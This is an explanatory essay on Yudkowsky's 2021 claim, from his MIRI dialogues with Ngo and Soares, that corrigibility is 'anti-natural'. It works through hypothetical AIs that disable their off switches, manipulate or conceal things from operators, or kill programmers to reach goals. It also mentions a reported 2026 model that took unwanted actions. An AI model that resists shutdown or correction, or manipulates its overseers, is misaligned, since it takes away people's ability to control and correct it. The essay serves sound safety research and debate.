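# The claim that corrigibility is anti-natural in the 2021 MIRI dialogues

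## The dialogues and the claim

In AI safety research, an AI is corrigible if it lets its makers correct it, change its goals or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them. In a series of chat dialogues in late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky told Richard Ngo that a capable goal-pursuing AI would not naturally be corrigible, because the reasoning that makes it capable works against corrigibility. He called such a property "anti-natural", meaning that it does not arise by default and is hard to add. Ngo asked several times how this follows, and Nate Soares, the moderator, also tried to explain it.

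The claim has remained important since the dialogues. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a later restatement, mentions a draft passage from the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In that draft, the writers said the intuitions they had gained from working on corrigibility were the source of their strong confidence that alignment (making an AI do what its makers intend) is hard.

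### The people and the format

Yudkowsky and Soares both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep highly capable AI from causing a catastrophe. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, and Soares was its executive director. Ngo was from outside MIRI and worked at OpenAI by the time the logs appeared, according to the introduction to the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the series that contains the dialogues. The series also includes Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, who each have their own disagreements with Yudkowsky.

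Ngo and Yudkowsky held their first two discussions on 5 and 8 September 2021, in Discord channels that MIRI had set up for the purpose. Soares called the breaks and sometimes said what he thought the crux was. Between sessions, Ngo summarized both positions in a shared document, where Yudkowsky corrected him phrase by phrase. Soares added a long summary on 12 September. According to MIRI's index of the series, Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed on 14 September and finished their back-and-forth on 4 October.

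*2021 MIRI Conversations* names Bensinger as the editor who posted the logs. Bensinger edited them lightly, fixing typos and paragraph breaks, moving a few messages for clarity, and removing some names. The first log came out in mid-November 2021, and MIRI (2021) posted the third on 22 November. The last, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), was out by 28 February 2022, and MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced it the next day. A public question session, the *AI views and disagreements AMA* (2022), followed on the forum LessWrong on 2 March.

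Before publication, Yudkowsky asked readers not to report anything in the dialogue as his main idea or primary argument, because what he talks about depends on what the other person finds hard to accept. "Yudkowsky replied that" is a safer wording. He also conceded that he had arrived with things he wanted to say while Ngo had arrived with questions, so the early exchanges can look evasive. The shared document is therefore unusually valuable for establishing what he believed, since he edited it down to single words, while his chat replies are improvised and full of analogies.

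### The terms

Suppose a household robot is about to throw out its owner's tax papers, and she tells it to stop. A corrigible robot stops and lets her change its instructions. It doesn't hide the remote control beforehand or tell her that the papers are old newspapers. It also doesn't provoke her into switching it off. Yudkowsky counts that as a failure too, because he wants a system that lets people shut it down without steering them into doing so. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano uses the word more broadly, for an AI that also helps its makers find out whether they built the right AI and keeps them informed and in effective control. He credits the concept to Yudkowsky and the name to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety.

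*Consequentialist cognition* means choosing outputs for their expected results. A driver does this when she finds the bridge closed and takes the tunnel, but not when she turns left at the church because that is the next line on her instruction sheet. The moral theory called consequentialism is a separate matter. Yudkowsky also described consequentialist cognition more abstractly, as a search that uses one function to predict the result of each candidate action and another to score that result, then returns an action with a high score.

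*Expected utility* is the standard way to write such scores when the result is uncertain. An agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and picks the action with the highest sum. For example, a robot might value delivered coffee at 1 and everything else at 0, and face a 10% chance that somebody switches it off on the way. If it leaves its switch alone, its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it can disable the switch without losing anything, and nothing else can go wrong, its expected utility is 1. So it disables the switch, even though it places no value on survival itself.

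The calculation gives the same result for a robot that values tea or paperclips. This is *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same means, such as staying switched on. In a separate group chat in early September 2021, Yudkowsky put it as "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". He counted manipulating people and concealing the manipulation among the convergent means.

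A *pivotal act* is a use of an early powerful AI that stops anyone else from building one that destroys the world. Yudkowsky expects that once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and can scale to dangerous levels, a few actors will at best have it to themselves for between three months and two years, and that one of them must carry out a pivotal act in that time. As an example, he described to Ngo an AI that builds self-replicating nanomachines which melt every GPU, the kind of chip on which most AI runs. He said he had a different, more easily aligned act in mind, which he did not name, and used this one only to convey how much power a pivotal act requires. Ngo first suggested a less drastic option, which was to have the AI make progress on alignment research faster than humans can.

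Pivotal acts are relevant to corrigibility because they determine how capable the AI has to be. Yudkowsky's claim concerns systems strong enough to perform one. He did not dispute that people can control weak systems. In the group chat he said there are plenty of things to do with AIs too weak to fool anybody, but that none of them would save the world.

### How strong the claim is

Yudkowsky did not say that a corrigible mind is impossible, though readers of the logs could easily think he did, and Ngo's summaries repeatedly leaned towards that reading. On 8 September, Ngo summarized him as saying that alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this predicted failure unconditionally, while he predicted it only if people carried on as they were. Ngo added "on our current trajectory", which Yudkowsky accepted.

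Two days later Yudkowsky again qualified Ngo's wording, this time about the search inside a capable AI. Ngo had written that this search is so general that it will be very hard to constrain. Yudkowsky changed this to say that the search is general "by default", and replaced "it'll be very hard to" with "I don't currently see how to". He explained that he keeps saying "by default" because the work of surviving may consist of doing hard things that are not the default. Ngo had also written that, in Yudkowsky's view, no training regime produces an AI that spends 99% of its time on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky limited this claim to the training regimes that people come up with first, in the months or years before somebody else destroys the world.

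Most of these corrections concern search and alignment in general, and only the one about manipulation concerns corrigibility directly. Soares made the connection to corrigibility on 12 September, when he suggested that Ngo state outright that Yudkowsky thinks it possible to build an AI with almost any safety property, including "deferential" ones. On this view, such properties do not come by default, and they require a mastery of minds that probably takes a worrying amount of time to acquire.

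Yudkowsky made the same point by asking Ngo to imagine a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple methods that turned out to work. Someone with this textbook could write a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5. He compared these methods to ReLUs, a very simple component of neural networks that came into general use only decades after the clumsier sigmoids. Presumably the textbook would also explain how to build corrigible minds, but nobody has it yet. In the group chat, he said that an AGI could in principle be superhuman at designing proteins and nanosystems and still be corrigible enough not to want to improve itself further. In *AGI Ruin*, his later list of reasons for pessimism, he again measured difficulty by what people can do "in practice, using the techniques we actually have".

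It would be a mistake, though, to hear "by default" as a mild qualifier. When Soares compared shutting down an AI to scattering a laser beam, Yudkowsky welcomed the analogy and went further. Corrigibility, he replied, is not merely unrelated to what makes a powerful generator of plans. It is moderately strongly contrary to it, and so the default is a strong one. His evidence was a workshop at which a roomful of people spent several days inventing ever more complicated systems that would accept a shutdown, and saw every one of them fail. (Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues had posed the problem formally in 2015.)

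The claim therefore has two parts. The first is that capability works against corrigibility in a mind. The second is that nobody knows how to overcome this tendency, and there is little time to learn. Building a single corrigible mind with great effort and insight would not refute the first part, or the second as a description of the situation in 2021. But easily producing corrigibility by ordinary methods, in a system powerful enough to matter, would count against Yudkowsky's claim.

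### Two earlier statements

Yudkowsky had made the claim before his dialogue with Ngo. In an earlier comment on his disagreements with Christiano, he called deference "an unusually anti-natural shape for cognition". He granted that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than the whole of human values, but he doubted that supervised learning, in which a system trains on examples that people have labelled, would find it. His reason was that non-deference follows from almost any detailed form that thinking can take. He thought a simple utility function would not face the same obstacle.

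Yudkowsky illustrated this with the example of a human deferring to an alien. Christiano's idea, as Yudkowsky reconstructed it, was that a human who wanted to be corrigible towards an alien could manage it without great difficulty, so training should be able to produce an AI with the same attitude towards humans. Yudkowsky answered that a feeling of respect would not be enough. If the alien were truly bizarre and ate babies, a person trained from childhood to defer to it would still have her own ways of thinking, and as she grew more intelligent and followed her thoughts further, they would not lead her to deference. He also had trouble imagining that Christiano's approach would work on the first, second or tenth try within the first six months, so the shortage of time was already part of his argument. However, much of the example's persuasiveness comes from the baby-eating, which offends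 values the human already has. Whether a trained AI would have any such values of its own is a separate question.

The second statement comes from the group chat of early September 2021, where the other participants were mostly anonymous. MIRI (2021) published it on 11 November. Yudkowsky was listing reasons why corrigibility taught to an AI at a safe, low level of intelligence would fail to carry over to a dangerous level. He argued that more intelligent systems will have new kinds of thoughts and meet situations far from anything in their training. He then gave what he called "the hardest part to explain", that corrigibility is anti-natural. He said it is incredibly hard to find coherent planning behaviour in which an AI is willing to let somebody shut it off but has no reason to manipulate them into doing so.

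The coffee robot shows what he meant. Delivered coffee is worth 1 to it. If its designers make being switched off worth less than that, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch. If they make it worth more, the robot has a reason to get itself switched off, for instance by frightening its owner. Making the two values equal is the obvious fix, but it causes other problems. Later in the same chat, Yudkowsky told Steve Omohundro, a researcher who hoped to constrain AI with mathematical proofs, that corrigibility "runs counter to convergence and indeed coherence".

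In the older comment, the difficulty lies mainly in what training will find. The chat adds a second difficulty, which is that perhaps no tidy set of preferences would produce the behavior the designers want. A better training method would help with the first difficulty but not the second.

### The argument in four steps

In the September dialogues Yudkowsky never numbered the steps of his argument. Shah did so for Yudkowsky's pessimism as a whole, in the *Alignment Newsletter* (2022). On corrigibility alone, what Yudkowsky and Soares said comes to this:

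1. **Hard tasks need consequentialist plans.** A pivotal act takes a long series of actions that brings about one narrow outcome in a complicated world. Finding such a series means searching through possible actions for those that lead there.
2. **Plans that work are coherent.** Coherence is the property of choices that do not work against each other. Yudkowsky's example of its absence is somebody who pays five apples for a thing on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades an orange for an apple. A plan made of such trades gets nowhere.
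3. **Coherent plans resist correction.** A plan that reaches its target in many different circumstances includes ways of getting round whatever would push it off course. People who try to stop or redirect the AI would push it off course.
4. **Training will therefore yield capability without corrigibility.** Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network little by little to improve its score, tends to hit on general patterns that solve many problems at once. Those patterns bring the planning with them. They do not bring an exception for the makers' corrections.

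Yudkowsky's "by default" applies to his whole argument, even to the need for consequentialist plans. When Ngo wrote that an AI able to solve difficult tasks "will need" a general and flexible search, Yudkowsky objected that very little is necessary across all possible designs, and said he meant the designs people are likely to reach first.

Soares guessed that Ngo might well accept the link between effective plans and coherence, but disagreed that saving the world requires such plans at all. One can also dispute the step from coherence to resistance, by granting that effective plans are coherent and still holding that stopping when told to could be part of a coherent plan. The case against corrigibility in particular rests on this step, because the first two steps don't involve anyone who might want to intervene. The conclusion about training can also be challenged with experiments on trained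 systems, since it is a prediction about what gradient descent will produce.

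## Why Yudkowsky places the danger in the task and not in the mind

Early in the session of 5 September 2021, Ngo questioned the first step, that hard tasks need consequentialist plans. He suggested that people might build an AI that understands the world much better than humans do but is much less "agentic", meaning less inclined to pursue large goals over long periods. Yudkowsky replied that this would contradict his picture of the minds that current research is likely to produce, a picture in which hard problems are search problems.

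In Yudkowsky's abstract description of such a search, the system looks for an output *a* from a set A for which S(R(*a*)) is high, where R predicts the result of each output and S scores that result. In a chess program, A contains the legal moves, R gives the position a few moves later, and S rates that position. In a system that designs nanomachines, A might contain strings of DNA, and R would have to account for the chemistry, the laboratory and perhaps the people who work there.

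This description doesn't refer to desires or a self. Yudkowsky deliberately avoided his usual terms because he thought they had confused people. He complained that people who have seen one formal model of a consequentialist agent propose a slightly different design and assume it is exempt, like an inventor who thinks thermodynamics applies only to the engines in the textbook.

### Cars, cats and time machines

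In Yudkowsky's analogy, a system trained only to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, because steering, braking and reading the road are the same in both. Red cars stand for the useful task, such as designing a nanomachine, and blue cars for a dangerous one, such as outwitting the people nearby. Engineers can try to make the system refuse blue cars, but they can't easily make it very good with red cars and incompetent with blue ones. Yudkowsky was talking only about ability. He said the system might never drive a blue car, but it would be able to if anything inside it inclined it to do so.

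The analogy assumes that nanoengineering and manipulation are as similar as red and blue cars, which differ only in their paint. Ngo doubted this, and it is an empirical question. Yudkowsky cited the history of AI as evidence. In a 2008 debate with him, the economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many domains. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, then picked up many abilities from predicting text, with a simpler architecture than even Yudkowsky had thought necessary. He added that people can design cars even though they have no cortex dedicated to it, as they do for vision.

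Ngo accepted GPT-3 as evidence against Hanson, but said there was also a bias in the other direction, because people tend to lump different human abilities together as long as nobody knows the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that somebody who didn't know about eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any mind must both see and hear.

Yudkowsky thinks the useful and the dangerous tasks share general patterns, which he expects gradient descent to find. He called them *deep problem-solving patterns*. He argued that a difficult problem breaks up into many subproblems, and that although training could find a separate trick for each, patterns that work for all of them are easier to find, so many kinds of search will find those first. His example was human evolution. Our ancestors had more children because they chipped good flint handaxes and schemed well against each other,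 and brains that could do this could later build nuclear reactors, even though nuclear power had never helped those ancestors have children.

A system with *shallow* patterns has memorized a huge number of them, each covering only cases close to those the system has seen. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 worked largely like this. He did not list the deep patterns when Ngo asked for them.

On 8 September, Ngo tried to find where in an animal the search takes place. He said the visual cortex seems to recognize patterns rather than search for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that no animal is only a visual cortex. A whole cat finds the movements that catch a mouse, even when the mouse runs somewhere else. Yet the cat has little imagination to search with. Evolution gave it parts that tend towards catching mice, and each failed pounce adjusts bits of its brain, so the next time it uses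 the adjusted patterns. Somebody could inspect every neuron and find no search in any of them, even though the cat reliably catches mice.

So a system can be effective at reaching a goal without any part that plans. But the cat also partly supports Ngo's position, because it is competent at little beyond a few goals such as catching mice. Yudkowsky replied that humans do more explicit searching, which is part of why humans have spaceships and cats do not. In a 2007 essay, which a commenter quotes under the Ngo and Yudkowsky log, he wrote that chimpanzees can work backwards from food in a transparent box, through a chain of locked boxes, to the key they need first. As far as he knew, no animal outside the primates can do this.

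Yudkowsky asked people to picture a paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, as a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips later. Ngo recognized this as the *outcome pump* from Yudkowsky's early writing, an imagined device that makes a chosen outcome happen without any thinking inside it. If the programmers' deaths would lead to more paperclips, the machine emits something that kills them. Yudkowsky argued in response to Ngo that the danger lies in which outputs lead to which results, which is a fact about the world, and he counted "anticorrigibility" as part of that fact.

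The idea came from a story Yudkowsky had written about time travel in a universe where history has to be consistent. Nobody in the story planned any deaths, but the time loop killed the people who built the time machine, because they would have closed it if they had lived.

Yudkowsky conceded that a superintelligence would be weaker than such a machine, which could in effect buy the winning ticket in a truly random lottery. He used the machine to set a lower bound. If a person can see a way to get some number of paperclips, a far more capable searcher will get at least that many, since it won't overlook what the person noticed. He later called the thought experiment an attempted explanation and doubted that most readers had understood it.

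Even if this argument is right, it may not apply to every strong search. The time machine has a single target, and its outputs can affect any part of the world. A reader of the log contrasted it with an agent that plays Pac-Man perfectly. The agent's outputs affect the world, as all outputs do, but its best strategies are harmless. Its result function covers only the maze. Whether a search is dangerous therefore depends on what it is about as well as how strong it is.

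### Ngo's objections

Ngo pointed out that GPT-3 can do a fair amount of reasoning with very little agency. He said he would have been much less optimistic if language models had first needed training in complicated simulated worlds. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 relies on memorized shallow patterns. He suspected that "Stack More Layers", his name for making such networks bigger, would not by itself lead to true AGI. He expected the dangerous system to have a setting that makes it more powerful. GPT-3 had no such setting, but people can set MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, to search more deeply.

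According to this reply, GPT-3 is both safe and weak because it is shallow. The reply depends on the prediction that shallow systems will be unable to do the tasks that matter, and Yudkowsky said he could be wrong about that.

Ngo then described an intermediate case, an AI trained to do experiments that last hours or days. It might reason very well over such periods but lose track of its work after a month, because training never rewarded it for long-term memory. Yudkowsky answered with the example of Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (word fragments) that could then handle about 4,000. He counted limits on an AI's attention span among the obvious precautions, but he didn't think such precautions together would be enough to make an AI safe.

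Ngo also argued that human ambition comes from evolution, not intelligence. Our ancestors lived in harsh surroundings and in groups where seeking power was an advantage, whereas evolution hardly selected for skill at science. An AI as good at science as Einstein should therefore be easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. He added that the genome passes on so little knowledge that each person has to relearn almost everything. This bottleneck, which neural networks do not face, pushed humans towards general learning and agency.

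Yudkowsky accepted the point about the bottleneck and, broadly, even the comparison with Einstein. But he replied that people who don't know what science and conquest have in common will overestimate how far they can develop one without getting the other.

In a later conversation, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, asked Yudkowsky why an AI could not learn a real aversion to stealing, as most children do, instead of an aversion to getting caught. Yudkowsky replied that children have innate machinery for this, and estimated how little genetic information could specify it. The genome has 3 billion base pairs, each with four possibilities, or about 750 megabytes. If 90% of that is junk and a tenth of the rest wires the brain, the wiring takes up 7.5 megabytes. Evolution built human morality within that limit and under particular ancestral conditions, and he thought gradient descent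 on an enormous network would not reproduce it.

Yudkowsky, too, traces many human drives to the peculiarities of evolution, but he treats the pursuit of power differently. In a comment on Ngo's summary, he wrote that sufficiently smart people reason their way to changing the world, whatever other motives they have. The two positions are consistent, since instrumental convergence would lead even someone with no innate liking for power to seek it. But his view of power-seeking assumes that the system has a large goal, and Ngo was asking why it would have one.

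Ngo's most developed proposal was a planner that only describes plans. It takes a situation, which can be hypothetical, and a goal, and writes out what would lead from one to the other. Ngo argued that such a system reasons about consequences but doesn't choose its words to bring anything about. Yudkowsky agreed that the proposal was coherent and said the planner might be noticeably less dangerous. But he objected that training on hypothetical problems might produce a system that cares about more than hypothetical problems, just as natural selection for offspring produced people who care about more than offspring. A plan that would kill its readers in the hypothetical situation might also kill its readers in the real one. And if somebody types in the real situation, the planner becomes the dangerous kind of system without any internal change.

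Soares noted that writing a plan differs from carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that the planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from carrying it out too. He also did not think it helps much to put a person between the plan and its execution. If a superintelligence designs a nanomachine, it makes little difference whether the DNA sequence goes straight to a laboratory or somebody retypes it into an email.

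But the difference between the planner and its plan matters a lot for corrigibility. If the planner only answers questions, it has no reason to keep itself running until people use the answer, so its makers could switch it off at any time. The plan might well be deadly, and it might resist interference once people carry it out, but Yudkowsky's replies don't show that the planner itself would resist a shutdown.

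Ngo asked whether training could at least produce an AI that spends 99% of its thinking on solving the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who carry out the plan. He accepted that the AI itself might not distinguish the two, but he expected it to help if the trainers only let it output a short, high-level description. Yudkowsky compared this to hoping to keep only the good part of a potion. He also said that 1% is far too much. If a system works on nanomachines for 1,000 hours, that leaves ten hours for thinking about how to kill its operators, and he thought the share would have to be so small that the system never completes such a thought. As for short plans, he said he could write a program that very safely prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", but in his view the danger comes from finding a plan that people could not have found for themselves.

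Later that day, Ngo asked how much extra reward an AI nanoengineer gets from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at nanoengineering. This was a more promising question, and in principle one could measure the answer. Yudkowsky replied that humans didn't get nuclear power through rewards for nuclear power. Ngo thought this was true only of creatures that have to learn new goals in every generation, which brought them back to the genetic bottleneck, and they didn't take the question further.

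Yudkowsky allowed that a narrow AI might build nanotechnology the way a beaver builds dams, with specialized abilities and no grasp of the wider world. On whether anyone could make one, he said "Perhaps, but not by default", and he called it one of the more plausible miracles to hope for. Much depends on whether nanotechnology requires the same kind of thinking as protein folding, the problem that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had largely solved. Yudkowsky didn't believe it does, but he said that if it did, people could perhaps just use a successor to AlphaFold 2, which would be equally safe.

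### From the work to the system

Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about the plans it outputs. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for "nonwet water". He said the work is consequentialist, not the system that does it. This makes the claim easier to defend, since a plan that brings about a narrow result obviously leads to a particular outcome. But corrigibility is a property of systems, so the argument needs a further premise about what kind of system can do the work.

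A reader raised this problem in the comments on the published log, distinguishing outcome pumps, which reliably bring about some result as measured by an outside observer, from consequentialists, which make their own predictions and use them to choose. A competent consequentialist is also an outcome pump. The reader took MIRI to be claiming the converse too, that a system can only be an outcome pump by being a consequentialist inside, and mentioned fires and black holes as counterexamples. A fire can burn down a forest from almost any starting point, whatever the wind direction, without predicting anything. The reader suggested that the claim might hold only for pumps that somebody can aim at different targets. The reader also asked how Yudkowsky would answer a question from Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, about whether agent-like behavior implies an agent-like architecture.

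Yudkowsky told the reader to forget about consequentialists and think only about powerful outcome pumps. He wrote that one should understand the work before the engines, because nearly every key concept is implicit in the notion of work. A human may occasionally do such work without the dangerous effects, but he attributed this to peculiarities of the human engine that more general pumps won't share. His reply did not answer Garrabrant's question. The reader suspected that physicists had instead arrived at the concept of work by studying particular engines.

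Yudkowsky may not need to answer Garrabrant to conclude that powerful outcome pumps are dangerous. A device that reliably brings about a distant result despite all obstacles will deal with people who are in the way, whatever goes on inside it. He needs more to conclude that capable AIs will be incorrigible. AI companies train a system on many tasks and hope that it will use its abilities where they direct it. Such a system might be capable of all the reasoning that a hard task requires and never apply it to its own off switch. Yudkowsky doubted this because he expected the first sufficiently capable systems to learn deep patterns in a general form. His first step therefore depends on a forecast about training that he considered true by default but not necessarily true, and the time machine example can't establish that forecast.

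### Theorem-proving in 2021

Mathematics is a good test of the first step because a computer can check a proof without referring to the outside world. Here A contains the possible proofs, R gives a proof checker's result, and S is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. This search may be very powerful, but it doesn't involve people.

On 5 September, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. He imagined one AI that sets theorems and another that learns to prove them, until the second is far better than any human but still has no goals about the real world. Yudkowsky replied that his model ruled out very little, but that Ngo was underestimating how much theorem-proving overlaps with other abilities. He said people prove theorems with the same reasoning they use to make handaxes and deal with other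 people. He thought that anyone who knew what that reasoning was would find it more plausible that a theorem-prover could learn to make handaxes and manipulate people.

Another commenter on the log found a weakness in this argument. Evolution never selected humans for proving theorems, so they had to do mathematics with abilities they had for other reasons, and would have done so whether or not mathematics requires those abilities. The human case shows that one kind of mind can both prove theorems and handle people, which is only modest evidence about other kinds.

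Yudkowsky then considered a case where aliens would hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory that he treated as only slightly beyond human reach. He conceded that people could then try to build a shallow mind that memorizes a vast number of proof patterns through self-play and never understands mathematics as deeply as humans do. He wasn't sure the width of its memory and the depth of its search would be enough, but his model allowed for it. The concession did not cover the AI that Ngo said he had in mind, which would understand mathematics *more* deeply than humans and perhaps understand little else.

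Later in the session, Yudkowsky said that mathematicians pursue goals, since they prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. A prover with parts like GPT-3 would therefore need an outer program to direct its search, like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go. But this outer program might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself. He thought it plausible that a superhuman prover of formal theorems without agency would be much easier to build. He said he would switch to that approach at once if a proof alone could save the world.

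Yudkowsky did not extend this to science. A machine can check a proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. A scientist also forms hypotheses about the real world and designs experiments, which means searching for set-ups that have particular effects. Ngo thought an AI could have a little of these abilities without having a lot. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the underlying facilities. He said that asking the sixteenth century for a single mRNA vaccine is not very different from asking for a hundred million.

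### The proofs of 2026

AI now proves theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, but it got there through general-purpose models rather than the shallow, specialized prover of Yudkowsky's concession. In July 2025 an OpenAI large language model (LLM), the same kind of system as GPT-3, reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*, quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called it "an LLM doing math and not a specific formal math system". In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a new general-purpose reasoning model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart.

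Two larger results followed in the autumn. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, is mathematically well defined. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, an unreleased model produced the proof, and five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November. The announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), dates the proof in ordinary mathematical language to 9 September and the finished computer-checkable version to 16 October.

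On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he developed it with an internal version of Claude. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day.

All this is compatible with the analogy of the red and blue cars. The models behind the unit-distance and Riemann results are general systems that are also very good at mathematics. But they aren't a proper test of the analogy, because AI companies wanted general systems and trained them on nearly everything. Testing whether ability in mathematics brings other abilities with it would require a powerful AI trained only on mathematics.

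Yudkowsky's doubt about stacking more layers looks worse than it did in 2021, since language models have gone much further than he expected. But he doubted only that stacking layers "alone" would be enough, and recent models are not just larger copies of GPT-3. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it designed the unit-distance model to work by itself for very long periods, and that the same persistence led to unwanted actions in other tasks. A system that can keep working on a problem has something like the dial that Yudkowsky found missing in GPT-3. Ngo had hoped that AIs would lack this persistence because nobody would train it into them, but OpenAI did so deliberately. The unwanted actions are some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the ability to solve hard problems extends to getting around obstacles, though they come from a single model.

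It is harder to say whether the proofs are shallow or deep. Yudkowsky proposed a test to Ngo in which you give a system an example slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails. Models that solve previously unsolved problems pass this test. But the Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the proof by the 1990s. This suggests that the proof took a great deal of work more than a new depth of understanding.

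In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that an earlier OpenAI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis combined many things people had toyed with, but that the proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different at first glance. Alpöge says in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that he guided Claude to a promising setting and it then far outpaced him. His account partly supports another of Ngo's suggestions, that humans can fill in the gaps for less general AIs. The proof is 17 million lines long, and mathematicians are still working out which ideas in it are new.

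Yudkowsky took the Riemann proof as a warning. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the methods should generalize to anything one can definitely test, including improving AI itself. He compared the news to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of partly enriched uranium, not yet fit for weapons. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky's claim is also limited to what can be definitely tested. A computer can check every attempt at a formal proof, but nobody knows whether a pivotal act can be broken down into parts that it could check in the same way.

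Understanding AI also recalls a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware to give itself the best chance. Claude and Alpöge produced their proof without doing this. The task is the same in both cases, so the danger in Bostrom's story must also depend on how much of the world the system can reach and what it will do for a slightly better chance of success. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that he always considered mathematics the easy case, and that he had allowed for a harmless prover in 2021. But neither he nor Ngo can tell from a finished proof what the system would have done if somebody had tried to stop it halfway through.

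## Soares's restatement: plans that work and plans that can be interrupted

By 12 September 2021, a week after the first discussion, Soares suspected that Ngo had not understood two of Yudkowsky's points. He added several pages of notes to the shared document, which appear near the end of the first Ngo and Yudkowsky log. They cover the middle of the argument, from plans that work to coherence and from coherence to resistance. Soares thought it was too early to debate the argument. He wanted Ngo to paraphrase it to show whether he had understood it, and he asked Yudkowsky to point out errors in the notes.

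### A plan for getting rich

Soares first proposed that the consequentialism is in the plan, not in the thinking that produced it, much as Yudkowsky had located it in the work. Soares wrote that saving the world probably takes a plan that forces history into a narrow band of outcomes, because if a few simple actions were enough, people could just get started. He then imagined a plan that supposedly does the same for a more modest goal, wealth and acclaim, by founding and running a Silicon Valley startup.

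The plan is nothing to fear if it wouldn't work. But to succeed almost every time somebody carries it out, whatever obstacles come up, it must contain general instructions for recognizing competitors and responding to them, possibly including superhumanly good ways of finding and exploiting their psychological weak points. Soares called these course-correcting mechanisms. He argued that a plan with such mechanisms is scary even if no agent with objectives wrote it, because the same kind of mechanism could serve any target.

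Soares admitted that one document covering every contingency is unrealistic. A real system would replan as events unfold, which is easier because it only has to handle the problems that are starting to arise. He counted this as a plan too. He applied the same reasoning to a popular safeguard in which an AI keeps proposing plans and humans keep re-evaluating them. If that arrangement reliably produces a narrow outcome, he wrote, the AI and the humans together are carrying out a consequentialist plan.

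This proposition is hard to dispute because it is nearly a definition. Anything that reaches the same outcome from many different starting points has to respond to the differences between them. People disagree about how much structure the plan must have to do this.

### Oranges and apples

Soares's second proposition was that a plan good enough to work is "pretty consequentialist in practice". He contrasted such a plan with what GPT-3 would write if asked how to save the world, which he said would be vague. If forced to supply the details, a large language model would produce a plan that ignores circumstances, calls for impossible actions and includes steps that defeat each other. The steps of a working plan reinforce each other. Soares borrowed Yudkowsky's comparison with a laser, whose synchronized light waves form a narrow beam over a long distance, while the light of an ordinary lamp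 spreads out.

In Soares's example of a plan whose steps work against each other, someone trades 5 oranges for 2 apples and then trades 2 apples for 4 oranges. Each round leaves her with the same number of apples and one orange fewer. If she starts with 20 oranges, she has 4 left after sixteen rounds, too few for another trade.

Giving up 5 oranges for 2 apples makes sense only if an apple is worth at least 2.5 oranges to her, and giving up 2 apples for 4 oranges makes sense only if an apple is worth at most 2. If she wants oranges at all, these can't both be true. If she drops the second trade, she behaves like somebody who values an apple at, say, 3 oranges.

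Soares argued that when a plan succeeds in chaining together many actions that help each other, it looks as if one consistent preference governs it. He did not mean that every blunder is really an inconsistent preference. He compared his claim to one about picturing a maze. A maze imagined at random will almost certainly not match the real one, so the picture is accurate only to the extent that you add walls in response to evidence of walls. You might still add a wall for political reasons, or leave a distant part blank because it's dark and you have limited time. Soares thought the claim about mazes should feel almost tautological, and that the claim about plans was of the same kind.

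For mathematical support, he said that a wide variety of theorems show, from different angles, that "a plan lacking in clumsiness, is possessing of coherence". He did not name any. Several people have since argued about whether such theorems exist and what they would prove.

### From wasted oranges to expected utility

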